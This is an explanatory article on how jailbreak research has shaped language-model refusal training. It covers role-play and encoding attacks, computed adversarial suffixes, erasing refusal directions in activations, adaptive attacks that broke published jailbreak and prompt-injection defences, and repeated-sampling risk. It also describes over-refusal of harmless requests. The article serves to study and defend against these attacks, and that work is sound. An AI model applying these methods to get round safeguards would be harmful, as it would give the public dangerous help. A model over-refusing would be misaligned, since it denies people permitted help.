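# How attacks on refusals have shaped the safety training of language models, and how long the gains last

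## What is refusal training, and what counts as an attack on it?

Refusal training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models. Without refusal training, a model that follows instructions will help write a phishing email as readily as a wedding speech. Developers therefore use safety training to teach the model which requests to decline and how to answer sensitive ones, such as those about self-harm. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request because its rules forbid it. Since 2022, users and researchers have kept finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the model to give the forbidden help anyway.

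### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, which doesn't teach the model to refuse. The developer runs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The model also learns the chemistry and computer security in the text, and later training doesn't remove that knowledge. OpenAI (2023), in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, conceded that a model retains a latent potential to generate harmful content after fine-tuning.

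Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned a pretrained model into an assistant in three steps. First, contractors wrote example replies, and the team fine-tuned the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative replies to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning. The assistant answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT.

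Developers can train a model to refuse through the example replies, at the preference stage, or both. Ouyang and colleagues hardly did either. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noted that OpenAI's project had included no harmlessness training, and they added some at Anthropic. Their crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at every turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Others did red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. They tried to provoke harmful output and picked the *more harmful* reply. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming.

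From these comparisons the researchers trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) that gives each reply a score $r$. The difference between two scores corresponds to the probability that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. In the red-teaming data, the reply that the attacker marked as more harmful counts as the rejected one, so harmful help scores low and refusals score high. Reinforcement learning then moves the assistant towards high-scoring replies, with a very small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The assistant learns a tendency to refuse, not a list of banned topics. This tendency is strong on requests that resemble the training data and of uncertain strength on others,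 which explains most of the history of jailbreaks.

Human comparisons are slow to collect, but a model can also supply preferences. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer prompts from earlier red-teaming, criticise each answer against a written principle, and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. For the preference stage, a model instead of crowdworkers judged which of two replies better fitted a principle. The method used about ten principles in place of tens of thousands of human labels for harm, but people still labelled helpfulness.

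### Refusal and over-refusal

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares how two versions of GPT-4 responded when asked where to find cheap cigarettes. The early version declined, saying it could not help anyone obtain illegal or harmful products. A later version warned that smoking is harmful, then listed discount tobacconists and duty-free shops. The first reply is an over-refusal, because the model declined a harmless request that resembled a harmful one, and the second is a compliant answer. If the user had said they were thirteen, declining would have been an ordinary refusal and the right reply. The request is the same in both cases, so a model that responds only to the word "cigarettes" will get at least one of them wrong.

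Over-refusal appeared as soon as developers trained for harmlessness. Some of Bai and colleagues' early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team reasoned that a model can probably score very well on red-teaming prompts by replying "I can't answer that", which only requires recognising a harmful request, while being helpful is harder to learn. The data made the problem worse because workers always picked the more harmful reply, which taught the model a lot about what to avoid but little about how to answer a bad request well. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

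OpenAI trained refusals more directly in GPT-4. During reinforcement learning, a classifier with a written rubric labeled each reply as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an evasive or rambling style, forbidden content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. To make the line between the two more precise, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones as similar as possible to the originals, and checked that GPT-4 answered them.

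Any figure for resistance to attack needs the over-refusal rate beside it. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe from jailbreaks, and useless.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and what the attacker can reach

In a jailbreak the user attacks the model, whereas in a prompt injection a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. People confuse the two often enough that the software developer Simon Willison wrote a post explaining that they are different (Willison, 2024). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that the harms differ too. Jailbreaks are mostly used to get content that would be dangerous to the public, while injections are used to harm particular users by stealing their data or deleting their files. A model resists a jailbreak by refusing its user, but it resists an injection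 by ignoring the hidden instructions and continuing to serve its user.

An attacker's options depend on how much access they have to the model, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

- **Text only.** The attacker sends inputs and reads replies, as anyone with a chatbot account can.
- **Text and probabilities.** The attacker also sees the scores that the model assigns to each possible next token. A change of wording may leave the visible reply a refusal and still make compliance slightly more likely. Someone who can see that can build on it.
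- **The weights.** The attacker holds the model itself. They can read its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and calculate which changes to an input would push hardest towards a forbidden answer.

Everyone has the third kind of access to an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model, and may then not need a clever input.

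Attacks also differ in how the attacker finds them. A static attack is fixed in advance, like a list of prompts that worked on last year's models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the input to the particular defence, usually over many attempts and with feedback from each. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area, so the attacker can reuse it instead of finding a new one for each request. These categories overlap, since an adaptive search may find a universal jailbreak that other people then copy and use as a static attack.

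The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains the forbidden help. This rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets and who judges success. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred tries will succeed about 63% of the time. To check how consistently people judge success, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had three reviewers re-rate a sample of 1,000 attacks and compared their ratings with the attackers' own. Agreement was 0.32 for five-point ratings and 0.49 for a simple yes or no, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. How to judge success was still an open question in November 2026, when it was the subject of *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

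### The first attacks to enter the training

That study by Ganguli and colleagues is also the fullest record of how attacks first fed into safety training. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. It used comparisons from the attacks on one of these models to train the preference model, which it then used to train the assistants. Assistants trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, but plain models and models given only a prompt asking for good behaviour did not.

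The test was fairly gentle. Conversations mostly ran to four turns or fewer, about 50 people made some 80% of the attacks, and the same pool of workers supplied both the training data and the test. More tellingly, Anthropic's own staff found in informal tests that they could get harmful output by asking the model to play a malevolent character, but the released dataset of the workers' attacks contained none of that type.

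ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with the same weakness, and users began jailbreaking it at once, according to O'Brien (2023) in *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards*. OpenAI (2022) had admitted in its launch post that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and said it was using a safeguard classifier, a filter separate from the model's own refusals, to warn about or block some unsafe content. Reporters at Tech Monitor found that ChatGPT refused a dangerous request when it was put plainly, but was much more forthcoming when the request was set inside a fictional role. By the following spring jailbreaking had become a hobby, which enthusiasts compared to a video game in Metz (2023), *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. By August researchers were studying the prompts in circulation, in *Do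 Anything Now* (2023).

OpenAI used further training to counter the jailbreaks. *MIT Technology Review*, quoted by Willison (2023) that March, described a method in which one chatbot attacks another and the successful attacks go into ChatGPT's training data, in the hope that it will learn to ignore them. Training a model on attacks paired with the desired behaviour is called adversarial training. For GPT-4, released the same month, OpenAI also collected rankings from people who were trying to get round the model's refusals. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It also wrote that training on the attempted jailbreaks improved robustness but "does not fully solve the problem", and recommended monitoring for abuse as well.

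### Why the stakes have risen

In 2022, successful attacks mostly produced unpleasant text. The most common categories in a sample of Anthropic's data were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying, and bullying. When crowdworkers asked for help with explosives or drugs, the researchers were not sure that anyone involved knew enough chemistry to judge whether the answers were accurate.

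Models have since become able to give real help with dangerous requests, so a failed refusal can do far more harm than an embarrassing screenshot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures understate what current models can do. In one of the institute's studies, people with no scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those using only the internet. In computer security, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, a model for the first time completed tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

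The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though for some kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. A gap like that is not enough to show that past attacks led to lasting improvements in safety training, which requires evidence both that the attacks changed the training and that the change lasted. For the early years, developers' own papers show that attacks did change the training: Anthropic used red-teaming comparisons to train its preference model, and OpenAI included attempted jailbreaks in GPT-4's ranking data. Only people who attack the finished model, knowing or guessing what it has learned to decline and adapting when an attack fails, can test whether the improvement lasted. OpenAI's 82% can't show this because it comes from a fixed set of test prompts.

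## Why could early safety-trained models be talked out of refusing?

By mid-2023 researchers were attacking finished models and trying to work out why the attacks succeeded. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) blamed two weaknesses in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Other teams studied whether a computer could find jailbreaks automatically, and what changes inside a model when a jailbreak works. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, so their success rates are now only of historical interest. The diagnoses remain relevant because people designed later training methods to address them.

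### Two ways for safety training to fail

A chatbot learns to produce likely text in pretraining, to do what the user asks in instruction training, and to refuse harmful requests in safety training. These objectives usually don't conflict. Competing objectives arise when a prompt is written so that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or by producing very unlikely text. Some of Wei and colleagues' attacks added instructions about the form of the reply, such as how it should open. The model tends to follow these instructions because developers penalise it for refusing harmless ones. Once the reply has opened agreeably, the model carries on and answers, because replies that open this way rarely turn into refusals in the text it learned from.

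Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training never included. Encoded text is the clearest example. GPT-4 learned a common encoding during pretraining and could follow instructions written in it, but probably nobody had trained it to refuse harmful ones.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods, including one that left the request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their 32 harmful requests came from the developers' own red-teaming, so the safety training should have covered them. The researchers labelled every reply by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

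| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Best role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of simple attacks | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The last row, which the researchers called an adaptive attack, pools 28 static attacks that they had fixed in advance. The lack of adaptation makes the result worse for the models. At least one of the three best attacks also worked on 96% of 317 new requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3. The researchers hadn't looked at these requests while designing the attacks.

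The content of the added instructions mattered, as it should if competing objectives are real. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of requests, while telling it to begin with a neutral greeting worked on 6%. Rules against the usual language of refusal worked on 25%, and the reversed rules worked on none.

Mismatched generalisation implies, more surprisingly, that a more capable model can be easier to attack. The results for the encoded requests support this. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't decode them and gave harmful answers to 3%, while GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%.

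Every role-play attack in the study failed against Claude v1.3, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. The model also refused a harmless control request when it came inside one of these role-plays, which is over-refusal. Other kinds of attack still got through, and for every harmful request, at least one of them worked. This is an early hint about how long training gains last, because the training stopped role-play attacks but did not make the model safe from the others.

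The two failure modes are much less useful for predicting which attacks will work on which model. Dictating an agreeable opening worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4 but never on Claude v1.3, although Anthropic had also trained Claude to be both helpful and harmless. It is also easy to attribute almost any successful jailbreak to one of the two modes afterwards. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the pair as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) looked for mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

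Wei and colleagues also argued that making models bigger would not solve either problem. The conflict between objectives comes from the training itself, because the method that Ouyang and colleagues used penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained state, even while it learns to be safe. A bigger model also has more abilities for safety training to cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't flag a harmful request written in an encoding it can't read.

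The argument seems right, but it only rules out scale *alone* as a cure. The study's evidence on scale is also mixed. GPT-4 was weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo against encoded text but somewhat stronger against role-play, where the best prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and 97% to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Attacks that a computer can find

These attacks still depended mostly on people thinking them up. Automatic search had a poor record against safety-trained chatbots, but *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed why that record was not good evidence that the training worked.

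Researchers tested Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot whose developers had fine-tuned it to avoid toxic output, with two existing methods that search for inputs that trigger a chosen output. The better method made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time, compared with up to 84% for GPT-2, an older model without safety training. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, the researchers built test cases with a guaranteed solution. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare output, then tested whether the search methods could find any input with the same effect. The better method succeeded in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could change ten times as much text. Because it failed in most cases where a solution was known to exist, its low success rate against Vicuna didn't show that Vicuna was robust.

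Carlini and colleagues then attacked chatbots that accept images, and succeeded every time on all four systems. Searching for an attack is much easier with images than with text, because pixels can be changed slightly and words can't. They conjectured that a better search over text would break text-only models as well. This didn't strictly follow, since an image might put a model into a state that no text can produce.

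A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, presented an effective search for a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text added after a harmful request, that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The researchers used the weights of open models to guide the search and looked for a single suffix that worked across 25 harmful requests. On 100 requests not used in the search, the resulting suffixes succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta.

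Suffixes computed on open models also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers had never seen. On 388 harmful requests, at least one of a small set of suffixes succeeded 86.6% of the time against GPT-3.5, 66.0% against Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% against Claude 1 and 46.9% against GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of these models complied more than 8% of the time. So having the weights of one model could be enough to attack another through its ordinary chat window. Training a model to resist a published suffix didn't stop the attack either, because an attacker could compute a new one.

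Zou and colleagues suspected that suffixes transferred between models partly because some of the models were related. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT conversations, which makes it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, the commercial model that the suffixes broke most often. The researchers therefore warned against reading the lower success rates against newer models as progress. Claude's low rate may also not be entirely due to training, since its chat interface seemed to have a separate filter. But the relationship between models can't fully explain the transfer, because the suffixes also worked on models that had probably been built quite differently.

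The claim that attacks transfer between models has held up less well than the claim that they can be computed. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have patched by then. Transfer among open models was inconsistent: suffixes from the original study's best combinations of models didn't raise the attack success rate, on average, on three of the models, and suffixes computed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot failed on the 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers found that this search doesn't reliably produce better suffixes, but they didn't rule out that such suffixes exist.

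Their comparison of training methods is more useful for improving refusals. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were highly susceptible to attack, while models that had been through a preference stage were very hard to break, even with suffixes computed directly on them. Counting refusals of plain harmful requests would have missed this difference. A model that the researchers trained to imitate a Llama-2 chatbot gave harmful answers to 0.2% of such requests, against 0% for the original.

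*Snare* (2026) later found that suffixes computed on a base model almost never worked after the model had gone through a light round of additional training. That result applies to old suffixes. An attacker with access to the retrained model can still search for new ones, which is a harder test of the model.

### What happens inside the model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined what a jailbreak does to a model's internal activations, a question that neither Wei nor Zou and their colleagues could answer. It studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

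One can think of a model's activations at a given step as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The team recorded these points for 128 harmful requests $H$ and 128 harmless ones $B$, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H}\mathbf{x}(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B}\mathbf{x}(p)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(p)$ is the list of numbers for request $p$ at a particular layer and position, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. For example, if each list had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1), the direction would be (4, 0) and only the first number would matter. The team computed such a direction at many layers and positions and kept the one that affected refusals most with the fewest side effects.

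A difference between averages is only a correlation, so they tested whether changing this direction would change the models' behavior. When they erased it from the activations while the model was running, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. When they added it, models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. So the direction controls refusal, and someone with the weights can remove it permanently.

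The finding also suggests how suffixes work. Arditi and colleagues compared a successful suffix with random text of the same length on one small model. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random text, but the suffix suppressed it almost to the level seen with harmless requests. With the suffix, the parts of the model that contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

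That was one suffix on one model, but Ball, Hasrati and colleagues later computed 10,000 suffixes for each of four models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). In three of the four, the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on a new request was how far it pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. The new request's similarity to the original hardly mattered. Searching for suffixes that pushed the activations further raised the success rate on one model only from about 1.4% to 2.1%. They found no significant predictors for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, where very few suffixes worked.

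### More than one direction

Some of Arditi and colleagues' results fit poorly with the idea that a single direction controls refusal. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but to only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Llama-2's prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording alone didn't explain the gap. It is hard to see how a prompt could restore so much refusal if refusal depended entirely on one direction. The team presented their work as an existence proof and noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

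*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found further directions that control refusal. Every model tested had a cone of up to five dimensions in which every direction could switch refusal on or off. Some directions were also independent, meaning that erasing one barely changed how strongly the model expressed the other. In one small model, erasing four or more of these independent directions together disabled refusal more thoroughly than erasing the original direction.

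The original finding holds in a weaker form. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks that the model can't do. Each category had its own direction, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Roughly 30–50% of refusals in the categories unrelated to safety remained after the direction for safety refusals was erased. So changing a single direction is a good way to control refusal, although that direction doesn't capture everything that produces it.

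Recognising harm is also separate from refusing. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a different direction for each, and a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. *HARC* (2026) compared how three attacks affected the two signals. A role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that recasts requests as code suppressed both, so the model represented the request much like a harmless one.

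These two results fit well with competing objectives, where the model represents the request as harmful but complies anyway, and mismatched generalisation, where it doesn't represent the request as harmful. But the third attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, *raised* the refusal signal and pushed the harmfulness signal below zero, which neither of Wei and colleagues' failure modes predicts.

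Timing also matters. In *HARC*'s tests, both signals came back strongly during the replies to the role-play and rewriting attacks, too late to stop an answer already under way. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked at the prompt instead. They copied activations from harmful prompts into matching harmless ones to see where this would cause a refusal. The effect was strongest just after the harmful word and weaker at the end of the prompt. A suffix comes after the harmful word, and since these models read from left to right, it can't change what the model has already computed. The early signal therefore often survives the attack, which is promising for detecting jailbreaks but leaves open why the model doesn't act on the signal.

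Strengthening the harm signal is not enough either. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) added the harm direction back during an attack that supplies the start of the model's reply, but found no setting that selectively restored refusals.

### From diagnosis to training

Zou and colleagues proposed adversarial training on computed attacks. They were unsure whether a model trained this way would stay equally useful, because making older machine-learning systems more robust had usually made them less capable. The work on internal directions led to training that targets the model's activations. Wollschläger and colleagues cite an improved form of adversarial training from 2024 that builds on the refusal direction. *HARC* proposes coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions so that an attack can't easily suppress one without suppressing the other.

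| Weakness | Historical evidence | Kind of training it prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | In 2023 Wei and colleagues got harmful answers to 22% of requests to GPT-4 by dictating an agreeable opening | Training a model to return to a refusal after its reply has started to comply |
| Mismatched generalisation | In the same study, encoding worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Safety training on more varied inputs, and training a model to reason about its rules |
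| Attacks that a computer can find | In 2023 Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on open models that worked on 2.1% to 86.6% of requests to five commercial models | Adversarial training on automatically generated attacks |
| Refusal that depends on a few internal directions | In 2024 Arditi and colleagues switched refusal off and on in 13 open-weight models | Training that acts on internal activations, including coupling the signals for harm and refusal |

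## How can a lasting gain be told from an apparent one?

Developers usually support a new kind of safety training by showing that known attacks no longer work. A model can pass that test and still fail against an adaptive attack. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran static and adaptive attacks on the same models, and for some models the results differed greatly.

The evaluation includes three jailbreak tests. The first uses fixed prompts built on competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and the second puts requests into ciphers and other encodings. The third, PAIR, uses a second language model that keeps rewriting the request to get past the target's refusals. Each score is the percentage of attacks the model resisted.

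| Model | Fixed prompts | Encoded requests | Adaptive rewriting (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

Grok 4.1 Fast looks as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the fixed prompts, but the adaptive attack succeeded 62% of the time against Grok and 4% against Claude.

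A high score in the last column does not prove a lasting gain. The PAIR attack dates from 2023, so developers have had years to train against it, and nobody tailored it to these models. Over-refusal may also explain part of Qwen's score. In one test of harmless prompts that sound sensitive, Qwen3.5-27B answered only 43%, while Gemini 3 Flash answered 91%. All the commercial models in the table are small, fast versions, so the scores may not apply to their developers' largest models.

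### Attacks designed for the defence

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tried to break 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The team used four kinds of attack, which all repeat the same loop: propose inputs, score the results, and use the best inputs to propose better ones.

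- **Gradient attacks** use the method by which Zou and colleagues computed suffixes.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures against one defence. The team also gave this attacker the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of promising inputs and has a language model produce variations on them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.
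- **Human red-teaming** took the form of an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge.

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by computer | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model's internal activations | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
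| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96%, against 2% for static attacks |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for static attacks |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for static attacks |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
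| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Of the twelve defences, only RPO and circuit breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten defend against prompt injection, so most of this evidence concerns a related problem.

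Nasr and colleagues drew four lessons. Small, fixed test sets are misleading because a defence can fit the known attacks without stopping new ones. Automated attacks can show that a defence is broken but, as with Vicuna, their failure can't show that it is robust. People still find attacks that automated methods miss. The models that researchers use to judge whether an attack succeeded are unreliable, so the team checked its successful attacks by hand.

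The third lesson rests partly on 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both the competitors and the search attack attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the competitors in all 29. This comparison favors the competitors, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of up to several hundred people beat it, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. So the result supports having many people attack a system, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than an automated attack.

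The researchers had seen the same pattern in image recognition. Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it, and for a decade researchers published defences that others soon broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Training helped when it used new attacks computed against the model as it learned, though it protected only against the kinds of attack used. Training on a fixed set of altered images didn't hold up. Nasr and colleagues think that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were ten years ago, because researchers have gone back to reusing old attacks.

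Defences for language models are harder to test than image defences. Algorithms that needed little computation broke image defences more reliably than any person could, so a defence that survived them had passed a serious test. No algorithm for attacking text is that reliable, so Nasr and colleagues compare the problem to computer security, where experts write attacks for one particular system.

Their own numbers also can't be compared across defences, because the team followed each original paper's test procedure and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that it is better than circuit breakers. The team left out a class of agents that set their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, since that design would make injections fail in most of the scenarios. The underlying model could also matter more than the defence added to it. With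 Spotlighting, the search attack succeeded 99% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% on GPT-5 mini.

The biggest limitation is that the team deliberately didn't measure how hard each defence was to break. Its competition data suggest that this difficulty could matter. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.4% succeeded with MELON protecting it. MELON counts as broken, yet an attacker there would have needed many more attempts. The data are noisy, though. In another scenario, Spotlighting raised the share of successful submissions against a smaller Gemini model from 28.8% to 43.7%.

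### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

A low success rate per attempt protects a model only if attackers give up early. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that attempts are independent. Then $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.5%, a developer who tries each request once will see about one failure in 200 requests, which looks excellent. An attacker who makes 500 attempts at a request will succeed about 92% of the time. If training halves $p$, the attacker needs only about twice as many attempts to reach the same success rate.

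An attacker may not need a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old and small open-weight model. The model gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but when they sent each one 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, their strictest automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42%.

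Real requests don't fit the formula because some are much harder than others. If half of a set of requests succeed 1% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 0.5%. But after 500 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on about 50% of them, not the 92% the formula gives. Using an average rate in the formula overstates the attacker's success over many attempts.

Estimating a separate rate for each request leads to the opposite error. A request that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts will probably fail every time in a test of 100, and the formula will then predict that it never succeeds. In 1,000 attempts, it would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

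Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this error. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker sends many random variations of a request and keeps the first harmful reply. The researchers used results from 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. When they applied the formula to each request separately, the predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average. In one case, the formula predicted 77% when the actual rate was 93%.

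They did better by modelling how the success rates were spread across requests, which cut the average error to 1.7 points. If $F(n)$ is the share of requests that still resist after $n$ attempts, their estimate for a larger number $N$ is

$$F(N) \approx F(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how many very hard requests the set contains. For example, if an attack still fails on 20% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.5, it will fail on about 2% after 10,000. The spread of difficulty across requests also affects comparisons between attacks. One attack on GPT-4.1 mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

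Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand attempts, so a curve fitted to the first few attempts makes a model look more resistant than it is. Biroli's alternative has five parameters, which describe how hard the requests are and how much they vary. Biroli fitted it to at most 100 variations per request on two small Qwen models, and it predicted the share of requests still resisted at up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

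After enough attempts, the model still refuses only the hardest request in the test set, and the curve describes that one request. A test set of 400 requests therefore can't show how well a model would resist rarer, harder ones. Most of Biroli's experiments also added noise inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do, instead of changing the text, but a check with altered text gave the same general picture.

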